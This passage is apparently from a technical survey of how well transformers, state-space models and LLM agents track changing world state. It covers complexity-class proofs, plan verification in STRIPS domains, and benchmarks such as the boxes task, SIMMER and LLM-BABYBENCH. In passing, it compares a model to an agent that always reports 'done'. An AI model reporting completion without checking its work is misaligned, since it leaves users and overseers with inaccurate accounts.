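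But Merrill and colleagues prove that this form leaves S4 and Mamba in TC0 as well. In S4 the matrix *A* is the same at every step, so the product is a power of *A*. In Mamba it is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor and never mixes with the others. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product. Earlier researchers had argued that linear state-space models can imitate any RNN, but their argument assumed an unlimited number of layers.

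Merrill and colleagues then trained small networks on three problems, each with 60 possible updates, so only the rule for combining updates differs. The first uses the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and is as hard as S5. In the second, the order of updates matters, but the problem is in TC0. The third is addition modulo 60. They measured how many layers each architecture needed to pass 90% accuracy on whole sequences. A one-layer RNN handled all three problems at every length tested. On the first problem, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer, as the theory predicts.

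They also needed more layers for the order-dependent problem inside TC0, although the theorem does not rule out a constant-depth solution. Either these architectures cannot express that solution, or training does not find it. So a trained transformer may fail at a task even if the task is in TC0. S4 and Mamba did at least as well as transformers here, using the same number of layers or fewer.

Applying a non-linear function at every update removes the limit, which turns the model back into an RNN. Letting each token determine a full matrix *A* also removes it, because the token for a shuffle can then apply that shuffle to the state. Merrill and colleagues built a model of the second kind, and one layer of it solved all three problems.

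*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes several later designs. Models that multiply their state only by positive factors cannot track a light switch, because each press has to reverse a sign. Tracking shuffles also requires negative factors, because swapping two entries of the state reverses the sign of their difference. Gated DeltaProduct allows negative factors and builds each update from several reflections. A swap is a reflection, and any rearrangement of *k* objects takes at most *k* − 1 swaps, so enough reflections per token can represent any shuffle.

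M²RNN uses a non-linear update. Its state *H* is a matrix instead of a list, which gives it much more room:

*Z*ₜ = tanh(*H*ₜ₋₁*W* + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ),  *H*ₜ = *f*ₜ*H*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *f*ₜ)*Z*ₜ.

Here *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ come from the current token, and *W* is a learned matrix. The function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, and *f*ₜ sets how much of the old state is kept. Mishra and colleagues prove that this update can perform any state-tracking task over a fixed, finite set of states.

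In a test on shuffles of three objects, with training sequences of length 128, M²RNN and an older non-linear RNN stayed at 99.5% accuracy or better up to length 512. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then got worse, although in theory it can represent the task. A related model, Gated DeltaNet with negative factors, did not learn the task at all, though earlier work had reported that it could. The experiment shows that the two non-linear RNNs stay accurate on inputs longer than those in training, but shuffles of three objects are not NC1-complete, so it does not test the kind of task that separates the complexity classes.

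Non-linear updates are still slow because nobody has found a practical way to run them in parallel along a sequence without weakening them. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried using M²RNN for just one recurrent layer in models that mix recurrent layers with attention, which a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens. Accuracy improved as much as it did when M²RNN was used for all the recurrent layers, and training slowed by at most 6%.

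### Writing down each state

A transformer can also overcome the limit without a new architecture by writing out its reasoning. For the swaps in the table, it would write C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to compute it. The next pass starts from the written result and can use all its layers again.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a transformer of constant depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In the proof, each token is the output of one gate. To write it, the model looks up the gate's two inputs, which are either in the original input or among the tokens already written, and computes the result. For S5, the number of tokens needed grows only in proportion to the number of shuffles.

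Li and colleagues show that a much shorter chain, of about log *n* tokens, leaves the model in the same complexity class as no chain at all. A shallow circuit can try every possible chain of that length at once and keep the one the model would have written. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 different chains. The content of the chain also matters. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, models that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than models that answered directly.

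They also trained small transformers on S5. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, which is chance with five possible answers. Written steps also give a model more correct examples to learn from, which could explain some of the benefit. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements at each position without being able to read them back. Only the models that could read them back solved the task well.

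The theorem guarantees that a suitable model exists for each input length, but the model may be different for each length. The method also requires an agent replaying 300 actions to write about 300 states. If each line has a 0.1% chance of error and errors go uncorrected, the whole chain is right only about 74% of the time.

### Whether training finds this reasoning

Proving that some setting of a network's weights solves a problem does not show that training will find that setting. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) close part of this gap in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They prove that a one-layer transformer without information about token positions learns, through ordinary training by gradient descent, to track states step by step, including on NC1-complete tasks.

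How well a trained model tracks state on inputs longer than those in training depends on how the actions relate to the states. If the states are the six positions of a dial and the actions are turns, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. In tasks with this property, the model stays accurate on much longer inputs. If the model instead tracks one of five objects being shuffled, different actions can have the same effect on that object, since 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move an object from place 1 to place 3. This overlap makes it harder for the model to concentrate its attention on the relevant parts of the text, so it stays accurate only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Experiments with a six-position cycle and with S5, the group of all shuffles of five objects, showed the same contrast.

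If the model instead records the positions of all five objects, exactly one shuffle leads from any arrangement to any other, as with the dial. The complete record is therefore one of the easier cases under Huang and colleagues' definitions, even though it contains more information.

When a model's skill does not extend to much longer problems, they prove that it can improve by training on its own reasoning. In each round, the model trains on reasoning chains it wrote at the current length, and can then solve problems twice as long. Going from 8 steps to 1,024 would take seven rounds. The model's size sets the maximum length it can reach this way.

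Those proofs assume that the training data includes the correct intermediate states. Developers often reward a model only for its final answer, and Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Their model is given a starting point and the links of two separate chains in jumbled order, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Following an object through a list of shuffles is a similar task, since each shuffle links the object's old place to its new one. They use S5 to prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of the chain task in one pass.

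Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, even though it could also earn the reward by moving back and forth until it happened to reach the right end. They also prove that this carries over to longer chains than those in training. But training has this effect only if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. Without such easy examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. An agent rewarded only for completing long tasks might have the same difficulty learning to track state, though the proof covers a far simpler model.

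### Checking one condition

Most subgoals do not require tracking as hard as S5. In the gift-basket plan, whether the lid is closed depends only on the last action that opened or closed it, a problem that theorists call FlipFlop. Similarly, if "Put the candle in the basket" succeeds, the candle is in the basket, wherever it was before. A model can answer from the most recent relevant action alone. The gap between TC0 and NC1 is therefore very unlikely to explain why a model wrongly reports that a lid is closed after a dozen such actions.

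Tracking one fact can be as hard as tracking the whole state. For example, deciding whether object A is back in place 1 after a list of shuffles is as hard as the whole word problem. The difficulty comes from actions whose effect depends on earlier ones, such as "Alice and Carl trade coins", which doesn't specify which coins they hold. Merrill and colleagues note that their coin story is NC1-complete, but the format of a well-known test of tracking objects in boxes is not.

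Software agents can face the hard kind of state tracking. An agent might repeatedly swap the names of five configuration files and then have to confirm that the production settings are in the file called "config". If it relies only on its list of commands, it has to solve the S5 problem. If it opens the file, it can check directly, and for later checks it needs to account only for the commands it has run since.

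## Proofs about checking a plan from its list of actions

Transformers trained on short lists of actions often make mistakes on longer ones, even on tasks as simple as tracking whether a lid is closed. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, work out when a transformer can learn to check plans longer than any in its training data, an ability called *length generalisation*. Their answer depends mainly on whether every action actually changes the facts it is supposed to change.

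### Four kinds of planning domain

In STRIPS, the notation of the 1971 planner of the same name, an action has preconditions, a list of facts that it makes true and a list of facts that it makes false. Every other fact stays as it was. If *s* is the set of facts that hold before the action, the set that holds afterwards is

(*s* minus the facts made false) plus the facts made true.

A plan is *valid* if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. One impossible action makes the plan invalid, so checking a plan requires knowing the relevant facts before every action as well as at the end.

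A *domain* specifies the types of action and fact, and a particular problem adds the objects, the starting state and the goal. Sarrof and colleagues distinguish four classes of domain, which the table illustrates with a bag that may contain red balls.

| Class | What its actions do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | They only make facts true | Red balls go into the bag and never come out |
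| Well-formed | They change every fact on their lists, every time | Red can go in only if the bag has none, and come out only if it has some |
| General STRIPS | They may leave a listed fact as it was | Adding red to a bag that already has red is allowed and makes no difference |
| Conditional effects | They do different things in different states | One button adds red if the bag has none and removes it otherwise |

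Delete-free and well-formed domains are special cases of STRIPS, while conditional effects go beyond it.

### Checking by counting

In a well-formed domain, each fact alternates between true and false. Red goes in, comes out and goes in again, and no two additions can follow each other without a removal in between. Write 1 if the fact holds at the start and 0 if it does not. Then

starting value + additions − removals

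is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the fact holds. In a delete-free domain the rule is simpler still, because a fact holds if it was true at the start or if at least one action has added it. Neither rule needs the order of the actions.

This suits transformers because attention computes a weighted average over earlier tokens. If the weights are equal, the average gives the share of tokens with some property, such as being an "add red" action. Comparing that share with the share of "remove red" actions shows whether additions outnumber removals.

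Sarrof and colleagues build a complete plan checker from such counts. It counts the separators before a token to determine whether the token belongs to the starting state, the plan or the goal. It recognises each action by looking back a fixed number of tokens, and keeps a count of additions and removals for every fact. Before each action, it uses these counts to test the action's preconditions. It also counts the actions that fail this test, and accepts the plan if that number is zero and every goal fact holds at the end. The counts for different facts can run in parallel, so a longer plan needs no extra layers.

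### The red ball problem

Suppose the domain is general STRIPS and the bag starts empty. The plan is to add red twice and then remove red. The second addition changes nothing, and the removal takes out all the red balls. Two additions minus one removal gives a count of one, but the bag holds no red balls.

No other rule based on the totals would work. The plan "add red, remove red, add red" also has two additions and one removal, but it leaves red in the bag. The checker has to find the last action that affected red and determine whether it was an addition or a removal, which is the FlipFlop problem.

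In their proof, Sarrof and colleagues use a domain with one fact and three actions: switch the fact on, switch it off, and do nothing. The fact is initially off, and the goal is for it to be on. A plan is valid exactly when its last action other than "do nothing" is "switch on", so a transformer that could check plans in every STRIPS domain could also solve FlipFlop.

FlipFlop is trivial for a program that keeps a running record. A transformer has to give almost all its attention to the most recent relevant action, but standard attention gives every earlier token at least some weight, and older actions of the same kind can draw attention away from the latest one. A list ten times as long may contain ten times as many of these older actions, so a preference for recent actions that was strong enough in training may be too weak. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*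 (2023) includes a proof that small transformers can solve FlipFlop and an analysis of how this dilution makes attention fail.

Conditional effects lead to a different problem, PARITY, which asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, as in the light switch problem. Here the total is enough to determine the answer, but changing it by one reverses the answer. An averaging mechanism produces almost the same value for a list of 1,000 entries with 500 presses as for one with 501, but only the second leaves the light on.

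Sarrof and colleagues show that checking plans for the puzzle Lights Out requires solving PARITY. In Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours, and the goal is to turn every light off. The proof starts with all the lights off and picks two lights whose presses affect different sets of lights. It turns any string of the letters *a* and *b* into a plan by replacing each *a* with one press of each chosen light and each *b* with two presses of the same light. The two presses for a *b* cancel out. The presses for an *a* turn some lights on, and the presses for the next *a* turn them off again. All the lights therefore end up off exactly when the string contains an even number of *a*'s, so anything that can check Lights Out plans of every length can also solve PARITY.

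### What the guarantee assumes about training

FlipFlop and PARITY are both in TC0, so circuit classes are not precise enough to explain why transformers have trouble with them. A more precise tool is *C-RASP*, a small programming language whose instructions roughly match what a transformer can do at every input length. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An extended version, C-RASP[Pos], can also use limited information about position, such as which token came immediately before. The counting checker is a C-RASP[Pos] program.

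Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that no such program solves FlipFlop or PARITY. The red ball example alone would not prove this, because C-RASP programs can do more than compare totals. For instance, they can count the positions at which one earlier count exceeded another.

They also prove that tasks with a C-RASP[Pos] program generalise to longer inputs, but only for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, this learner is given the right answer to every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. From all the transformers that reproduce those answers, it picks one that is as simple as possible, or nearly so. A simple transformer has few layers and attention heads, low numerical precision, small weights, and little attention to distant tokens based on position alone. If the task has a program, the chosen transformer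 is also right on every input of up to *n* tokens once *n* is large enough. This works because the preference for simplicity leaves only a finite number of algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for each one, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training is very different. If each action is one of three kinds, a list of 50 actions can take about 7 × 10²³ forms, and no model trains on all of them. Gradient descent adjusts weights step by step and does not search for the simplest transformer that fits the data. The theorem gives no value for "large enough", though later researchers have derived some bounds. The theorem covers models that learn a separate code for each position or use no position codes, but not models that use rotary codes, as many current language models do.

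For tasks without a program, the theorem offers no guarantee, and Huang, Yang and colleagues note that it does not rule out success at twice the training length. The prediction that transformers will fail on such tasks therefore rests mostly on experiments, which support it well. The researchers trained models on 17 simple formal languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a program and failed on the four that do not. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500, and the result held across different random starting weights. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), C-RASP explains why transformers show persistent glitches on FlipFlop.

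Longer plans often involve more objects, and C-RASP cannot handle a growing number of objects because its programs use a fixed vocabulary. Sarrof and colleagues therefore introduce *C\*-RASP*, in which the names of actions and types of fact are fixed but the number of object names can grow. It adds one instruction that tests whether the objects mentioned at two places in the text match, without naming them. For example, to check that a robot can pick up a ball in a certain room, a program can search the starting state for a statement that places the same ball in the same room.

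With this addition, every delete-free and every well-formed domain provably has a checking program that works for longer plans and more objects. Some general STRIPS domains and some domains with conditional effects have no such program. The proof of the guarantee again assumes an idealised learner, which must treat all positions and object names alike. Developers can encourage this by shifting the positions and object numbers by a random amount in each training example, so that a short plan sometimes uses high numbers.

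### Training on 100 actions and testing on 200

Sarrof and colleagues then trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Each input listed the starting state, the plan and the goal, and the model had to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The training plans had 11 to 100 actions and the test plans had up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy and chance is 50%.

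They compared two versions of each of three domains. In Colors, the actions put colours into bags or take them out. One version was well-formed and the other used general STRIPS. In Heavy Grippers, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Picking up a heavy ball requires a charged battery and drains it, and moving recharges it. One version was well-formed and the other was delete-free. Lights Out used a five-by-five grid. One version had conditional effects and the other had well-formed actions.

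In Colors and Heavy Grippers, longer plans usually had more objects, so the researchers also varied length and number of objects separately. These are some of the results:

| Test | Well-formed | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Colors, 100 actions, 13 objects | 99.98% | 80.2% (general STRIPS) |
| Colors, 100 actions, 15 objects | 99.5% | 66.6% (general STRIPS) |
| Colors, 181–200 actions, 15 objects | 99.3% | 63.5% (general STRIPS) |
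| Heavy Grippers, 100 actions, 81–100 objects | 100% | 99.5% (delete-free) |
| Heavy Grippers, 100 actions, 121–140 objects | 100% | 96.2% (delete-free) |
| Heavy Grippers, 180–199 actions, 140 objects | 98.1% | 90.1% (delete-free) |

The Colors results fit the theory closely. Models learned both versions almost perfectly at the training lengths, although the well-formed version took much less training. Accuracy got much worse on longer plans only for the general STRIPS version. The averages for that version leave out one of the four training runs, in which the model never learned even the short plans. The delete-free result fits the theory less well. The theory predicts success, and 90% accuracy is far better than chance, but it is still poor for a checker because one plan in ten is misjudged.

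In Lights Out, the models with conditional effects stayed at chance, even on plans no longer than those in training. The theorem does not explain this, since it concerns only longer inputs. Models were nearly perfect at all lengths on the well-formed version, although it has 512 actions instead of one press for each of the 25 lights. This version has a separate action for every on-or-off pattern of a light and its neighbours, so a corner light, which has two neighbours, has eight versions of its press.

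Rewriting a domain in this way can therefore make its plans far easier to check, but it gives the planner more work. To choose among the eight versions of a corner press, the planner must already know which of the three lights are on. An agent that has lost track of the lights cannot write such a plan correctly, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could write one.

The researchers used validation plans that included the longer lengths to choose which saved version of each model to test. This may have favoured models that generalise, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. The invalid plans also had a limited range of faults. In Colors and Lights Out, they contained only possible actions but missed the goal. In Heavy Grippers, some contained an impossible action, but it was always the last one. None of the tests required a model to notice an impossible action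 in the middle of an otherwise plausible plan, which is the case that matters most to an agent checking its steps.

### What a transformer can express and what it learns

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) reaches an apparently opposite result. It proves that a transformer can check whether actions are possible in any STRIPS domain with a fixed set of facts, including domains where actions may change nothing. For each fact, one attention head looks back from an action that requires it to the most recent action that affected it. If that earlier action made the fact false, the later one was impossible. The heads work in parallel, and a further step checks whether any found a violation.

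The two results are compatible. The proof by Núñez-Molina and colleagues uses *hard attention*, which looks at exactly one token, so older actions cannot interfere with the latest one. Standard transformers spread their attention over many tokens. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, whereas Sarrof and colleagues ask whether a model that learns from short plans will also check long ones correctly.

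Núñez-Molina and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments. They trained transformers to judge which actions in a list were possible, in five domains that included stacking blocks and delivering packages. Most training lists had up to 50 actions and most test lists up to 200. A model got a list right only if it judged every action correctly. Standard transformers got at least 99% of the training lists right, but only 24% to 58% of the longer test lists. Some of these models used rotary position codes, so the failure also occurs in models that C-RASP does not cover.

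A third design, which used *stick-breaking attention*, did far better, scoring 96% to 99.9% on the longer lists. This method works backward from the most recent token, giving each token a share of the remaining attention. The latest relevant action can then receive nearly all the attention, however many similar actions came before it. The standard form of attention is therefore the obstacle, and a fairly small change to it can solve the problem.

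The standard models had also learned more than their scores indicate. They had learned what each action does but could not apply that knowledge over 200 actions. Núñez-Molina and colleagues asked a model which facts were true after each action in a list, and used the answers to reconstruct each action's preconditions and effects. An ordinary planning program using the rules reconstructed from short lists solved all the test problems in four domains and 98% in the fifth. The rules reconstructed from the standard models using long lists were mostly useless.

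A conventional program does not have this difficulty if it is given the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions VAL, a tool that checks plans written in a standard planning language. According to the survey, the main challenge when a language model has to write the formal description is getting the model to describe the right problem.

### How far this applies to agents

Well-formed domains are common in planning research. Sarrof and colleagues examined the ten domains of the 2023 Learning Track of the International Planning Competition by hand and found that seven were well-formed. Some of these do not look well-formed at first. In Ferry, for example, the action that loads a car does not explicitly require the car to be off the ferry. But it does require the car to be at a port, and a car cannot be at a port and on the ferry at once, so loading always changes whether the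 car is on the ferry.

One of the exceptions is Satellite, where a satellite can take the same picture twice. No action makes "this picture exists" false once it is true, so a checker could still handle that fact by testing whether the satellite has taken the picture at least once. By the negative theorem, some STRIPS domains have no checking program, but a domain that is not well-formed may still have one.

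Many actions in ordinary software may change nothing, such as saving an unchanged file or switching on a setting that is already on. Checking these from the list of commands is the FlipFlop case. However, the theorems concern transformers that answer immediately, and a model that writes down the state after each action can avoid the problem. Each trained model also learned the rules of only one domain, using between 180,000 and 1.72 million examples. The experiments did not test models that read the rules of a new task in their instructions, as large language models usually do.

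Retries can also turn a well-formed domain into a red ball problem. Suppose a robot tries to put a red ball in the bag, drops it, succeeds on the second attempt and later takes the ball out. Unless the failed attempt is marked, the log will be "add red, add red, remove red". Subtracting removals from additions gives one red ball in the bag, although the bag is empty. A checker that strictly applied the domain's rules would reject the run, because the second addition should have been impossible. Going by the last action gives the right answer here, but it would be wrong if the removal had failed.

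## Controlled tests of state tracking

A general language model inside an agent usually has only a description of the situation, a list of changes and perhaps an example or two. Researchers can recreate these conditions by describing a small world, listing some changes and asking the model what is true at the end. Most of these tests give the model all the information it needs in the text, so wrong answers cannot be due to poor sensors.

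### The boxes task

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a widely used test of state tracking. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then describes up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. For example, Box 2 starts with a bag and a machine, and a map is later moved from Box 6 to Box 2. The model has to complete "Box 2 contains", and its answer is right only if it names the bag, the machine, the map and nothing else.

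The design responds to a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues, who trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations. The probe was right about three quarters of the time. But each instruction changed at most two beakers, so most beakers were still in their starting state, and many others were empty after an instruction to drain them. Kim and Schuster calculated that these easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe got 86.8% of them right, but only 3.1% of the rest.

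The boxes task has no instruction that empties a box, so no single sentence reveals the answer. Its objects, such as a book, a rock and a brain, have no usual place, so a model can't use general knowledge to guess where they are, as it could with eggs and a bowl. No test item has the same number of objects in each box as a worked example, which stops a model from copying the example's answer and changing the nouns. Kim and Schuster also report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box, because a model can answer for an untouched box by copying the first line.

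GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the starting contents of the box. Only GPT-3.5 clearly did better than guessing among the objects mentioned alongside the box. After seven changes to a box, it still named the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. None of these models wrote out intermediate states, but the GPT models listed all seven boxes in their answers and were less accurate when asked about only one.

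GPT-3.5 did much worse when some operations didn't name the objects being moved, as in "move contents of Box 1 to Box 2". With many operations, its accuracy fell almost to chance. This version is also harder in theory, because three such moves can swap the contents of two boxes if a third is empty, so a long enough list of moves can encode the S5 shuffles.

Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models' training on a lot of computer code explained the difference, since a programmer has to follow the values of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, using pairs of models that differed only in extra training. Extra training on code helped, clearly so in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Extra training on mathematics had no consistent effect, but this is weaker evidence because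 one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code data. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% of changed boxes right.

The same experiments show why untouched boxes should be scored separately from changed ones. Llama 7B was right about 97.9% of untouched boxes but only 4.3% of changed ones. Like the agent that always reports "done", it does well when nothing has changed to make its answer wrong.

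These models also answered without written reasoning. As late as May 2026, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* described pretrained transformers' ability on this task as real but limited, then examined the models' internal mechanism.

### Stories instead of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task underestimates models because it resembles running a program more than reading. They wrote templates for short, readable stories in which up to four objects move among up to four places, and asked where one object ended up. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level of complexity. When human readers had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on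 the hardest they saw.

The human participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. Those limits suit a study of ordinary reading, but not a comparison of what people and models can do with the text in front of them. Kim and Schuster report that they had no trouble with their own boxes task when they could reread the description.

The two tests also differ in how much a model has to track. To say where the key is, it often needs only the last sentence that moved the key. To say what is in a box, it has to start from the original contents, remove everything that left and add everything that arrived. Near-perfect accuracy at locating objects is therefore good evidence that a model can check whether a candle is in a basket, but weaker evidence that it can list everything in the basket.

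Drożdż and Heilbron also found that results depend on how the model is tested. They either had the model write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect place. When they compared probabilities, a model with just 410 million parameters matched the human readers, which counts against the view that tracking requires large models trained heavily on code. Training OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their written scores by as much as 52 percentage points but did not improve their results on the probability comparison. A model can therefore write the wrong answer even when it gives the right one a higher probability, but an agent's user sees only what it writes.

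### Predicting what actions do

Planning researchers distinguish questions about actions and change, such as whether an action is possible and what holds after it, from questions about finding a plan. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) concentrates on actions and change, including ramifications, which are indirect effects such as a spoon moving when its tea-cup is moved. According to *ActionReasoningBench*, *ACPBench* (2024) includes both kinds of question but covers mainly the fundamentals of actions and change.

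Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities on the same models in *LLM-BABYBENCH*, which uses a grid world with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. In the Predict task, a model reads a full description of the grid and a list of actions such as "left", "forward" and "pick-up", and must give the agent's final position and direction. The prompt included instructions to explore and compare several lines of thought before answering, so all the models could reason in writing.

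| Model | Easy levels | Very hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 97.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 2.8% |

Most of these models could track an agent in a single room but not in a maze. Written reasoning helped only when the model stayed on task. On one very hard level, Claude worked out the state after each action, as a person would. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, strayed from the task and sometimes questioned whether the description of the grid was correct.

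In the Plan task, the models had to write the actions themselves. DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 reached the target on nearly 80% of the small grids, while GPT-4o, which had been better than both at predicting, stayed below 30%. Choukrani and colleagues used only five random seeds per setting, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large. A model's skill at planning is therefore a poor guide to how well it can work out where a plan leads, which is the skill that step verification needs.

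The Predict task also leaves much of the state untested. Opening a door or picking up a key doesn't change the agent's position, so a model can answer correctly without keeping track of whether the door is open. Choukrani and colleagues say this is why scores on instructions to open or pick things up were close to those on plain navigation.

In another task, the models had to break a mission into subgoals, which a program then carried out. On the longest missions, where the program would normally have to add ten or more subgoals of its own, no model's list was enough by itself. An agent could verify every subgoal on such a list and still not finish the mission.

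### Plans that fail without an error

Grid worlds record few facts, and an action that breaks the rules doesn't work. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, where an action can work and still do damage. If a plan has a robot slice raw chicken and then cut salad on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds. The simulator marks the board as contaminated, passes the contamination to the salad, and records a failure if the salad is served uncooked. Lu and colleagues call this a latent failure, as opposed to an immediate failure, where an action is impossible and the simulator reports it. Some latent failures are irreversible. A cook who forgets to salt a soup can add salt later, but washing the board afterwards won't remove bacteria from the salad.

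Six models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 27B) each wrote plans for 100 dishes. The plans averaged about 27 actions. When the prompt asked only for a plan, Gemini 3 Flash produced the most plans without any failure, 17, and Llama 3.3 produced none. The share of plans with at least one latent failure ranged from 29% to 56% across models and was highest for GPT-5.4.

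The failures involve every part of an action's description. Many plans ignored preconditions, most often physical ones. For example, one plan has the robot grab an egg while it is holding a bowl, although it can hold only one object. Other plans made simple mistakes about effects, such as opening a refrigerator that an earlier step had opened or pouring from a container that was already empty. The most common latent failures involved effects that spread by contact, like the bacteria on the board. Some plans stopped as soon as the dish was ready and left the oven on, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a focus on the main goal.

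Some of these errors may not be failures of state tracking. The simulator requires the robot to wash a dirty egg before cracking it, but recipes seldom include this step. A model that skips it may correctly track where the egg is and what has happened to it, without having learned that the egg must be washed.

### Models that review their own plans

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could catch such mistakes themselves, using two methods. In Self-Refine, the model wrote a plan and then corrected it using a checklist that covered state tracking, preconditions, food safety, appliances and missing steps. In counterfactual foresight, the model wrote down the effects it predicted for each action before committing to it, looked for problems and revised the action if it found any. Neither method gave the model any information from the simulator. The table gives the number of plans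 out of 100 that had no failures.

| Model | Plan only | With a review afterwards | With a prediction before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 44 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two strongest models could find many of their own mistakes, and the weakest could find almost none. For DeepSeek, the review raised the average number of failures per plan from 6.5 to 7.1. After a review with a checklist, 65 out of 100 GPT-5.4 plans still had faults.

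Lu and colleagues conclude that checking each action in advance works much better than reviewing the finished plan. For the two strongest models, this holds for immediate failures but not latent ones. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in 14 plans after a review and in 17 with step-by-step prediction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 16 and 20.

The researchers tested the parts of the step-by-step method separately on GPT-5.4 to find out which ones helped. Asking the model only to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but barely changed latent failures, which went from 1.11 to 1.13. Asking it only to check for hazards halved latent failures to 0.55 but had little effect on immediate ones. A likely explanation is that a model told to track the state records the facts it treats as relevant, such as what is in the robot's hand, but leaves out contamination unless the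 prompt brings it up. Just showing GPT-5.4 some examples of latent failures cut its total failures by 40%, so much of the problem seems to lie in choosing which facts to track.

Feedback from the environment did not solve this problem. Lu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 act one step at a time and see the simulator's response, using Inner Monologue and a similar method, ReAct. Immediate failures almost disappeared, falling to 0.06 per plan with ReAct, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator did not report hazards when they arose, and each extra action the model took to get around an obstacle could create another hazard. An agent that treats the absence of an error message as proof of success would have accepted the steps that caused these latent failures.

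These experiments measure the plans that result from a review, not the reviewer's verdicts, so they don't measure the false accept rate. A model that noticed a fault but could not repair it would get the same score as one that noticed nothing.

### When the written state goes wrong

A plan written in advance shows the result of a model's beliefs about the world, but not when those beliefs went wrong. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents keep a written record of the world state and compared it at every step with the true state in a simulator. In their main task, StatefulPuzzle, an agent moves items among rooms and containers to reach a series of subgoals. At each step, the model chooses an action based on the record, updates the record from what it observes, and checks whether the action was valid, though this check doesn't affect what happens next.

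Song and Cai varied the number of things to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of preconditions that tie each subgoal to the current state (1, 2, 4 or 6). They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with up to 40 steps per run. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run with 5 things to track and in none with 20 or more. In a finer scan with one precondition per subgoal, success dropped at about 14 things to track.

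They argue that success would have declined more gradually if mistakes had added up one by one, and a rough calculation supports this. After 100 successes in 100 runs, the true success rate is very probably at least 97%. If each tracked item carried the same small, independent risk of error, four times as many items would lower a 97% success rate to 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The observed rate was zero, so either the risk per item or something else must have changed as the list grew. One candidate is the step limit, because the number of steps also had a significant effect on success and bigger puzzles may need more steps.

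The choice of task may also exaggerate the sharpness of the drop. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle as their main task because, in pilot runs, it was the only candidate that showed a steady decline with at least one sudden fall for both models. They found broadly similar patterns in two other environments, one with locked doors and switches and one with software tools that depend on each other's output, though extra preconditions mattered more there.

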